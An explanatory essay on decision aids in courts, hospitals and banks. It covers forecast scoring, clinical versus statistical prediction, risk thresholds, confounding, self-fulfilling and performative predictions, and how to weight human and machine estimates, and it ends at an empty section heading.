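# Human decisions aided by forecasts and counterfactuals: whether the advice helps, and who answers for the outcome

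## What it means to decide with machine advice

A decision aid is software that gives a person a score, a forecast, an estimate of what would happen under a different choice, or a recommendation. The person keeps final authority, the formal power to accept or reject the advice and make the decision. Courts, hospitals, child-protection agencies, banks and employers use such software.

Suppose a judge at a bail hearing has to decide whether a man arrested for burglary waits for his trial at home or in jail. A clerk hands the judge a forecast that the man has a 30% chance of failing to appear in court if released. A program calculated that chance from his age, his convictions and two earlier missed court dates.

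The 30% figure summarises what happened with earlier defendants whose records resembled his. How bad it is to jail a man who would have come back, compared with freeing one who does not, is a question of values, and two judges who both accept the figure can disagree about it. The program also lacks any fact that nobody entered, such as that the man missed those earlier dates because he was in hospital, or that his sister is in court and has offered him a room. Even with the forecast, releasing him requires an order from the judge.

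When a judge decides with machine advice, one question is whether the advice improves the judge's decisions. Another is whether the judge, who keeps final authority, is fairly answerable when a decision turns out badly. Researchers have tested such advice in a randomised trial with a real bail judge, and lawmakers have had to define when a human's involvement is more than a formality. The two questions are connected because if a judge cannot tell good advice from bad, the judge is a weak safeguard, and it is doubtful that the judge can fairly be blamed for the outcome.

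### Scores, forecasts and counterfactuals

The simplest advice a decision aid can offer is a pattern or a score, which sorts cases into groups. A risk score is a number or grade for how likely an unwanted outcome is in a given case. For example, the program might put the burglary suspect in group 4 of 6, where people miss court more often than in group 3. A score can rank people correctly without giving a probability for any of them. A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by some date, such as a 30% chance that this man misses his hearing on 3 March, and anyone can look up on 4 March whether he did. Counterfactuals are harder to check because they concern something that did not happen, or that will happen only if someone acts in a particular way.

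Writers on decision aids use the word "counterfactual" in three easily confused senses. One is the treatment counterfactual, an estimate of what would happen to a case under each available action. For the burglary suspect, it might be a 30% chance of a missed hearing if the court simply releases him and a 20% chance if it also sends him text-message reminders. A judge choosing between those two orders needs this kind of estimate, whether or not a machine supplies it. Grove and Meehl (1996) made this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They told clinicians who objected that they wanted to change behaviour, not merely predict it, that anyone who picks an intervention already believes it will change the odds.

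A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would have changed the model's output. The man would have been in group 3 if his record had shown one missed court date instead of two. This follows from how the program calculates his group, and it doesn't show that anything he or the court might do would make him more likely to come to court.

The remaining sense is the retrospective counterfactual, a judgment made afterwards about what would have happened had someone decided otherwise. If the judge releases the man and he breaks into another house in April, people will say, correctly, that jail would have prevented it. If the judge jails him, nobody will see whether he would have come to court, so there will be no comparable evidence if the detention was needless.

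### Grading a forecast

A single forecast that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court cannot be plainly right or wrong, because it allows for both outcomes. A long run of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a program is calibrated, about thirty of every hundred defendants to whom it gives 30% miss court.

The usual measure of overall accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), then averaging the squares. Suppose the program gives three defendants chances of 10%, 30% and 80% of missing court, and the first appears but the other two do not. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18.

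| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 (appeared) | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 1 (missed) | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 1 (missed) | 0.04 |
| | **Mean (Brier score)** | **0.18** |

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for the event not happening, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and need halving to match this scale.

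Brier worried about forecasters who gamed the scoring system by announcing probabilities they didn't believe. Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome removes the incentive to do this. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and announces *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honesty gives the best expected score. The second term is the uncertainty in the forecaster's belief, which only better information can reduce.

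Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone make a decision. In one set of ten real forecasts that Brier worked through, it rained three times. Someone who had said 30% on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but would have helped nobody decide when to carry an umbrella. Those forecasts would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which were closer to 0% or 100% on mostly the right occasions, scored just under 0.10. Similarly, a bail program that gave every defendant the court's average rate would be correct on the whole but would not help distinguish one defendant from another.

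### Clinicians against formulas

People were comparing human judgment with formulas before there were computers. Grove and Meehl trace the first such test to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his offence and his previous record, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed on parole but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

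In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies comparing two ways of making predictions. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the evidence mentally; in statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines it. Grove and Meehl later judged that the rule had equalled or beaten the expert in every one of these studies. Their 1996 article extended the count to 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business bankruptcy. They counted one method as better only if the difference in accuracy was substantial, roughly that between 50% and 60% correct. The rule was better in 64 studies, the expert was better in 8, and the two were about even in 64.

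In most of these studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, which makes the results worse for them. Experience and training made little difference to how well they did. But the studies compared a person alone with a formula alone, whereas a decision aid combines the two. Meehl had already described a case in which the person should overrule the formula. An equation gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

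Going against the aid's recommendation is called an override, and the standard argument for allowing it is still the broken-leg example. Grove and Meehl thought that professionals abused this example. They argued that experts and formulas are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed, they would be more accurate overall. They are not, so their departures from the formula must tend to be mistakes. A broken leg is a plain fact with a certain consequence, unlike a parole board's hunch about a prisoner's attitude.

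The arithmetic is correct, but it covers every disagreement, including those that arise because people weigh the same facts inconsistently from one day to the next. Grove and Meehl conceded that the disagreements might include a small set of sound, deliberate overrides, and that discouraging those might make matters worse. They knew of no study that had looked for such overrides.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, reported that when people could see a rule's prediction and amend it, the amended predictions were less accurate than the rule alone in the few settings studied. In one experiment, researchers asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently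 because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Picking award winners is very different from making decisions in court, and Dawes and colleagues regretted that so few settings had been tested.

Later research named two opposite habits. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other available information contradicts it. For example, a judge might hear that the burglary suspect has bought a one-way ticket abroad and still release him because the sheet put him in a low-risk group. Automation bias can also mean failing to notice a problem because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that would be acceptable from a person. A judge who disregards the program's 30% is averse to algorithms only if he would have given more weight to the same figure from a probation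 officer.

### Supporting managers instead of replacing them

While psychologists were asking whether a formula should replace the expert, business schools were building machines on the assumption that the expert should not be replaced. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* gives a central place to Michael Scott Morton's 1966 experiment, in which marketing and production managers used a screen and light pen to plan laundry equipment production. Power dates the term "decision support system" to a 1971 article by Scott Morton and Anthony Gorry.

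Gorry and Morton's 1971 working paper, *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, divided decisions by how fully the procedure could be written down in advance. Reordering stock is structured when demand, delivery times and costs are known, because a computer can do the whole job, using a rule to detect low stock and a formula to calculate the quantity to order. In an unstructured decision, the manager has to supply judgment and evaluation, and often has to work out what the problem is. Gorry and Morton saw the most promise for interactive computing in decisions between these two types, where a machine could handle some stages and a person the rest.

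By the end of the decade this had become a claim about performance. In *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, Scott Morton (1978) wrote that a human and a machine together make half-structured decisions better than either does alone. In his chess example, the computer would supply great openings from a database and calculate the endgame exhaustively, while the human would play the middle game, which programs then played badly. A manager would likewise be available to override the system when that seemed right.

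Scott Morton did not distinguish between two results that now have separate names. Augmentation means that a person with the aid does better than the person alone, and complementarity means that the person with the aid also does better than the machine alone. Suppose a judge makes the right call in 65 cases out of 100 and the program would make it in 75. If the judge reaches 71 with the program's help, that is augmentation, though on accuracy alone the court would do better still to follow the program every time. For complementarity, the judge would have to get at least 76 right with the program's help.

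Scott Morton's evidence for the stronger claim was that these systems spread rapidly through large companies, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. According to Power, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell reviewed the first fifteen years of research in 1988 and found the results encouraging, but not uniformly so. The chess example is also dated, because programs long ago overtook the best human players in the middle game too, removing the weakness that a human partner used to make up for.

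### The IBM maxim

The best-known argument for keeping a person in charge is about accountability rather than accuracy. It comes from a page of training material, supposedly from IBM in 1979, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. There is little evidence for that origin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post. The person who posted it gave the 1979 date and later said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivists searched for the page and could not find it. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making* on IBM's own website, nevertheless quotes the line and credits it only to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

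The maxim assumes that a human decision-maker brings accountability. A decision aid formally meets the rule, since the computer advises and a person decides, but whether it serves the rule's purpose depends on what the person does with the advice. Dawes and colleagues describe a case without a computer in which people did very little with it. In 1977 and 1978, the Pennsylvania parole board had ultimate responsibility for each release and acted on the recommendation of an interviewer who had met the prisoner. The board decided 743 cases and departed from the recommendation in one. Its members probably did not check the recommendations closely, because they would have found many to correct. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to whether parolees failed in the following year (the largest correlation was 0.06).

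## Why a forecast alone does not say what to do

The Pennsylvania parole board relied on ratings that had almost no predictive value. Even accurate ratings would not have settled how high a risk justifies keeping a man in prison, which is a question of values. Nor would they have shown what difference prison, or some alternative, would make to him, which is a question about causes.

### How high a risk is high enough

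Suppose a hospital can send a nurse to visit patients after they go home, hoping to keep them from having to return. Let B be the gain from visiting a patient who was otherwise going to return, C the cost of visiting one who would have stayed well anyway, and p the probability of a return. A visit then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. That is above zero when pB exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

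p > C / (B + C)

If B is 9 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/10, and the hospital should visit anyone whose risk is above 10%. Among 100 patients whose risk is exactly 10%, ten visits gain 9 each and ninety lose 1 each, so the gains and losses both total 90.

Doctors know this as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. This is the same formula with H in place of C. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering a test, which produces two cut-offs. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one and tests in between.

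The forecast supplies p but not B or C. In the bail hearing, two judges could therefore accept the same 30% forecast and still disagree about whether to jail the man, and more data about defendants would not settle their disagreement. A judge who thinks a missed court date is three times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 25% and would jail him. A judge who thinks they are equally bad has a threshold of 50% and would release him.

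Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, considered a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They scored each result by the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected cancer, 5 for an unneeded operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the score by 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold for intervening is a probability of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

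The cut-off that produced the fewest wrong classifications in their data was 31%. It caught 88% of the cancers and correctly cleared 85% of the benign tumours, whereas the 6% cut-off caught 98% and cleared only 61%. In 1,000 patients with the same share of cancers as in the data (41%), lowering the cut-off from 31% to 6% would mean about 41 fewer missed cancers and about 140 more unneeded operations. On the scores above, that would prevent death or severe illness in roughly 33 people and cause it in about 7. Anyone who chooses the cut-off with the fewest errors has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a missed cancer is no worse than an unneeded operation.

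Even an agreed threshold can change. Wynants and colleagues recount that in 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, and a national task force later raised it. A long waiting list also raises C, because each unneeded referral delays someone who needs one. A doctor or judge who sees only "high risk" on a screen is relying on values of B and C that someone else chose and the screen doesn't show.

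### Risk and effect

The formula uses a single B for everyone, so it assumes that a visit helps all patients who were going to return equally, which is often false. Suppose the hospital can afford 100 visits and can choose between two groups of at least 100 patients each. Group A might be people with heart failure for whom a nurse can do little, and group B people who mix up their tablets.

| Group | Readmission risk without a visit | Risk with a visit | Readmissions prevented by 100 visits |
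|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20 |

A program that ranks patients by their risk of readmission puts group A at the top of the list. Even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a hospital that follows the list prevents 5 readmissions when it could have prevented 20. To choose well, the hospital needs each group's risk both with and without treatment (a treatment counterfactual), and a risk score provides only one of these.

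When the treatment is meant only to prevent the forecast event, the risk threshold for using it can account for how well it works. Djulbegovic and colleagues set the threshold at the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction, which is the fraction of events that treatment prevents. Suppose a blood-thinning drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is about as bad as a clot. If the drug prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%. If it prevents only 20%, the risk has to exceed 10%. For a patient who dreads bleeding twice as much as clots, both thresholds double.

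Some evidence suggests that hospitals face the problem in the table. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that a program had correctly predicted at one hospital system, and judged that only 27 had been preventable at discharge. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* reports that extra support around discharge made no statistically significant difference to readmission or death within 30 days in a Swiss trial of 1,386 high-risk patients.

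High risk does not always mean small benefit, though. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) plotted effect against risk in five datasets and found that the relationship varied by field. In some datasets, ranking people by estimated effect did no clearly better than ranking them by risk. The study still concluded that even fairly biased estimates of effect would probably be the better guide for maximizing total benefit alone, a conclusion that field trials can test directly. The advantage shrank when benefits to high-risk people counted for more. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that there can be moral reasons to serve those at highest risk first, and that effects are much harder to estimate than risks.

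### Estimating what an action would do

The effect of a treatment is hard to estimate from records because the people who received it usually differ from those who did not. Statisticians distinguish P(Y given A), which is how often Y happened in the cases where A happened, from P(Y if we do A), which is how often Y would happen if someone imposed A on every case.

Suppose most of a hospital's nurse visits have gone to its sickest patients, and a visit lowers any patient's risk of readmission by 10 percentage points.

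| | 100 very sick patients | 100 less sick patients | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited | 80 patients, 50% readmitted | 20 patients, 10% readmitted | 42% readmitted |
| Not visited | 20 patients, 60% readmitted | 80 patients, 20% readmitted | 28% readmitted |

The 42% in the last column is P(readmission given a visit), and it is high because the visited patients were sicker to begin with. A manager who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that visits send people back to hospital. If the hospital visited all 200 patients, it would readmit half of the very sick and a tenth of the less sick, or 30% overall, compared with 40% if it visited nobody. Sickness here is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. A prediction market in which bets count only if a company goes ahead with some decision can mislead in the same way, since companies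 go ahead under particular circumstances.

The most reliable way to estimate P(Y if we do A) is to assign the treatment at random, so that the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance. Without randomisation, an analyst can compare similar patients, as in the columns of the table, but only if the records include every important confounder and have overlap, meaning that they contain both treated and untreated patients of each kind. If the hospital had visited all 100 very sick patients, its records would contain no unvisited very sick patients for comparison.

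Nobody can verify from patient records alone that they include every confounder. *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge*, a Swedish study of people aged 75 or older, matched patients who had received extra care after discharge with similar patients who had not. Those who received the extra care had a lower risk of readmission at 90 days, but according to the paper, unmeasured differences between the groups might remain and the findings are exploratory. Randomised trials are limited too, because they estimate average effects in groups and cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient under the treatment he did not receive.

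A forecast can be right about the past and still be dangerous as advice. The best-known case is a mid-1990s project on pneumonia, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model was a list of readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

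The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The data therefore gave the probability of death for asthmatics who received intensive care. To decide whom to send home, hospitals needed the probability that an asthmatic would die if sent home, which was much higher. Overlap was also poor, with few cases from which to estimate that probability, because doctors had rarely sent asthmatics home.

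The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but nobody could interpret it. The researchers assumed that it had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have corrected. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, and used simpler models instead. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new, interpretable model on 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that early and aggressive care explained those patterns too.

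A doctor can delete or reverse the asthma term in a readable model. This removes a recognised error, but it doesn't provide the death rate of asthmatics treated at home. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to find such numbers is usually unethical. It plainly is when it means withholding intensive care from people who need it. The objection is weaker for nurse visits when a hospital cannot afford to visit everyone and could draw lots.

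### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a hospital can miss such a mistake completely even if it checks the model's accuracy once it is in use. In the paper's example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre decides to give radiotherapy only to those with slow-growing ones, who seem likelier to live long enough to justify it.

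Fast-growing tumours, however, respond better to radiotherapy. Consider an invented example with 100 patients of each kind. With slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. With fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months and nobody lives longer, though some avoid side effects.

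The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from patients who died. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. When a model gives only two forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of those who died who had the lower one.

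- *Before the policy:* 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast-growing ones. The AUC is (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60.
- *After the policy:* 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 who died had fast-growing ones. The AUC is (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71.

The model seems to have improved because the centre withdrew an effective treatment from the patients it expected to die, and more of them died. An effective treatment can also make a model seem worse. Suppose that when doctors treat nobody for heart-attack risk, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors then start treating the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw a policy that had prevented 15 heart attacks.

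Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out that a change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before and whether the forecast event is desirable.

| Event forecast | Earlier practice | New practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Treat those likely to have it | Harm | Benefit |
| Unwanted | Treat everyone | Treat those likely to have it | Benefit | Harm |
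| Wanted, such as survival | Treat no one | Treat those likely to have it | Benefit | Harm |
| Wanted | Treat everyone | Treat those likely to have it | Harm | Benefit |

This table omits the model's accuracy on old records because that accuracy has no bearing on whether the new practice does harm. The results cover a deliberately simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and an earlier practice of treating everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, harm alongside a rising AUC did not require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups.

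A calibration check, by contrast, would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived after the change. But the model would also have failed the check if a new treatment had saved people. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, and in either case it was useless for deciding on treatment.

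They criticise American and European drug regulators for planning to monitor predictive performance above all. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after introducing a model is better, but other things change over the same months. They think the best test is to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compare how the two groups' patients fare.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

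In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges him a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. They ask what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results.

Their simplest mathematical example uses a biased coin, but it works equally well with borrowers. A bank lends to a risky group and a safe group of equal size. When everyone pays the same interest, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. The bank then sets each group's interest rate by its forecast of how many will default. For every 10 points by which the forecast differs from 50%, the group's default rate moves 2 points from its original level in the same direction. The bank forecasts 70% for the risky group, and 74%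 default. It retrains its model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues call this resting point performatively stable, because the model is now the best at predicting the outcomes it brings about. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, and retraining would leave it unchanged. But the interest rate causes 5 of the 75 points, and the bank could not tell this from its latest figures.

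A stable model need not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as a model's average error on the outcomes that follow from using it, and call a model performatively optimal if no other has a lower one. In the example, that model forecasts a default rate of 83% for the risky group, of whom 77% then default, and 17% for the safe group, of whom 23% do. Both forecasts are too extreme, but they push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict, so the Brier score is 0.183, slightly better than the stable model's 0.188. A weather forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting honest probabilities, but this is no longer guaranteed when the forecast can change the outcome.

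Retraining settles on a stable model only if outcomes respond mildly enough to changes in the model. If every driver avoids a road when a traffic jam is forecast and takes it when clear traffic is forecast, the forecast will be wrong every day and retraining will flip it back and forth forever. Even a stable model may be a poor one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can pass demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

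All these measures concern the forecaster's error. The borrowers would prefer fewer defaults, and to reduce them the bank would have to estimate the default rate at each interest rate it might charge. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats introducing a predictive model as an intervention itself, with effects to be estimated like those of a drug. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that this line of research looks for an equilibrium, when the proper response is continuing work by the institutions that use the models. The objection has some force in the bank's case, because more of the risky borrowers default at its equilibrium.

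### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions seem to need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker who pays for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Paying for the dance makes sense only if dancing causes rain. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the second policymaker needs to know only the chance of rain.

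They express the difference in an equation. If x is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂x)

The term ∂π/∂x is the value of the action when Y is held fixed. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, since an umbrella, for example, is worth carrying only if it rains. The product on the right is the value the action adds by changing Y, and estimating it requires knowing how the action affects Y. For an umbrella this product is zero, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A rain dance could be useful only by causing rain, so ∂π/∂x is zero and any value it has comes from the product.

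Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as a real example. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. Of the riskiest tenth of patients, 24% died in that period. Giving those operations to eligible patients at middling risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations across Medicare, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

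Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that umbrella problems are rare. They criticize the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight such systems, in areas including bail, hiring and lending, and reported finding no problem in which the best intervention could be chosen without a causal model. For instance, a school's program may correctly flag a pupil as likely to drop out, but tutoring won't keep her there if she is about to move to another city. In their 2023 draft, they called the whole practice "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden of justifying it on developers. In the 2024 version, they argue that the practice fails on its own terms.

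Wang and colleagues object that the surgery example assumes everyone at a given risk of death would benefit equally from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They checked whether riskier patients had more to gain, using visits to doctors for joint pain, physical therapy and injections as signs of need, and found no significant difference. This evidence is indirect, and much depends on it. For every futile operation it avoids, the plan delays surgery for nearly four people who would have lived. Little is lost overall if the patients who receive the operations instead gain just as much, but the plan could do more harm than good if they gain much less. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the plan covers only the riskiest 1%.

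The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A forecast is enough when the action cannot change the forecast event and is worth about the same to everyone for whom the event occurs. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, a worker deciding how much to save needs a forecast of how long she will be unemployed. But an employment office deciding whom to train needs to know whom training would help, and Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the predicted length of unemployment was unrelated to who would benefit. Another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, finding the young people at highest risk in order to target help at them, belongs with training and nurse visits because the help is supposed to change the outcome.

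Wang and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly when a prediction determines the decision. They acknowledge that it applies less when an official treats a score as one factor among several, as with a decision aid, or when little is at stake, as with holiday advertisements. But an official who has only a risk score must still judge what effect a decision would have, and will often be guessing.

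A forecast can guide only part of a bail decision. Jail almost guarantees that a defendant comes to court, so it removes nearly all the risk that he would miss a hearing if released. A forecast of that risk therefore gives a court most of what it needs to judge jail's effect on attendance, although courts can learn the risk only from defendants they released. The forecast doesn't show whether time in jail would make him more likely to offend later, or whether a milder measure, such as text-message reminders, would be enough. Wang and colleagues criticize risk scores for leading courts to focus on whom to lock up rather than on what would help people come to court.

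## When a person and a machine together can beat either alone

A doctor or judge with a good machine estimate still has to combine it with what she has found out herself. When her estimate and the machine's are of the same number, simple algebra shows how much combining them can improve accuracy and how easily it can reduce it.

### Weighing two estimates

Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and neither is biased, so their errors average zero over many patients. Let h be the standard deviation of the doctor's errors, a measure of their typical size, and m that of the program's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. If the doctor's estimate gets weight w and the program's gets 1 − w, the combination has an error variance (average squared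 error) of

w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

This is smallest when

w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. If the doctor's errors are typically twice the size of the program's (h = 2, m = 1), the program alone has an error variance of 1 and the doctor alone has 4.

| Error correlation r | Best weight on the doctor | Error variance at that weight | Error variance with equal weights |
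|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the much less accurate doctor can still improve on the program, but only if her estimate gets a small weight. Any weight above about 0.29 makes the combination less accurate than the program alone. If she simply averages the two estimates, the error variance rises to 1.45. That is far better than she would do alone, so the program has augmented her judgment, but the hospital would do better to use the program by itself.

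She adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5, which is the correlation that arises when her estimate is just the program's plus random noise of her own. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should be involved at all when she would do best to follow the machine.

A person and a machine can do better together only if the person has information the machine lacks or makes different errors, and someone knows how much weight to give each. Finding those weights takes records of past errors. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes how weights estimated from such records can be further from the best ones than equal weights are. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues also report that simple averages are hard to beat. Simple averaging suits forecasters of similar skill, but it would work badly for this hospital.

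People may also misjudge how closely a machine's advice is correlated with what they already know. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse people who treat the two as independent, although both draw partly on the same evidence. A doctor who has read a worrying blood test and then sees a high risk score based largely on that test may count the test twice.

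By the formula, the program's advice can make the doctor less accurate if the skills are reversed, so that her error variance is 1 and the program's is 4, with a correlation of 0.4. If she assumes no correlation, she gives the program a weight of 0.2, and her error variance rises to 1.06. She would have done better to ignore the program, although the right weight, about 0.06, would have lowered the variance to 0.99. In Amin and colleagues' model, advice does this kind of harm when the machine is weak and the shared evidence is substantial. As the machine improves, the pair may come to outperform both the person and the machine alone, but if people never learn to use the advice better, the machine alone eventually does best.

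People can learn by finding out the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of 74 published studies gave participants such feedback. Results tended to be better in those studies, but none varied the feedback to test its effect.

### Different errors

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much human and machine errors differ in one task. For the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same 4,800 pictures.

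A statistical model then combined the answers from two sources at a time, each a person or a program. It represents each source by a hidden score for every category, usually higher for the right one. The researchers used pictures with known answers to estimate how well each source separated right from wrong categories, how people's scores related to their stated confidence, and how strongly two sources' scores were correlated. For a new picture, the model calculates the most probable category. If a person says "bear" with low confidence and the program gives "oven" a much higher score than any other category, the answer will usually be "oven".

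The correlation between a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two programs. As a result, a person paired with a program often beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, which is usually harder than beating a single person and a single program. This could happen even when one partner was clearly less accurate, but only if the gap in accuracy stayed within a fairly narrow range.

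Confidence ratings helped. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both sides' confidence and their habitual mistakes, and 63.6% when it used neither. But the person supplied only a label and a confidence rating, and the model combined these with the program's answer to produce the final one. The experiment shows that combining the two could improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a person who saw the program's answer would have achieved the same improvement.

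### Testing for private information

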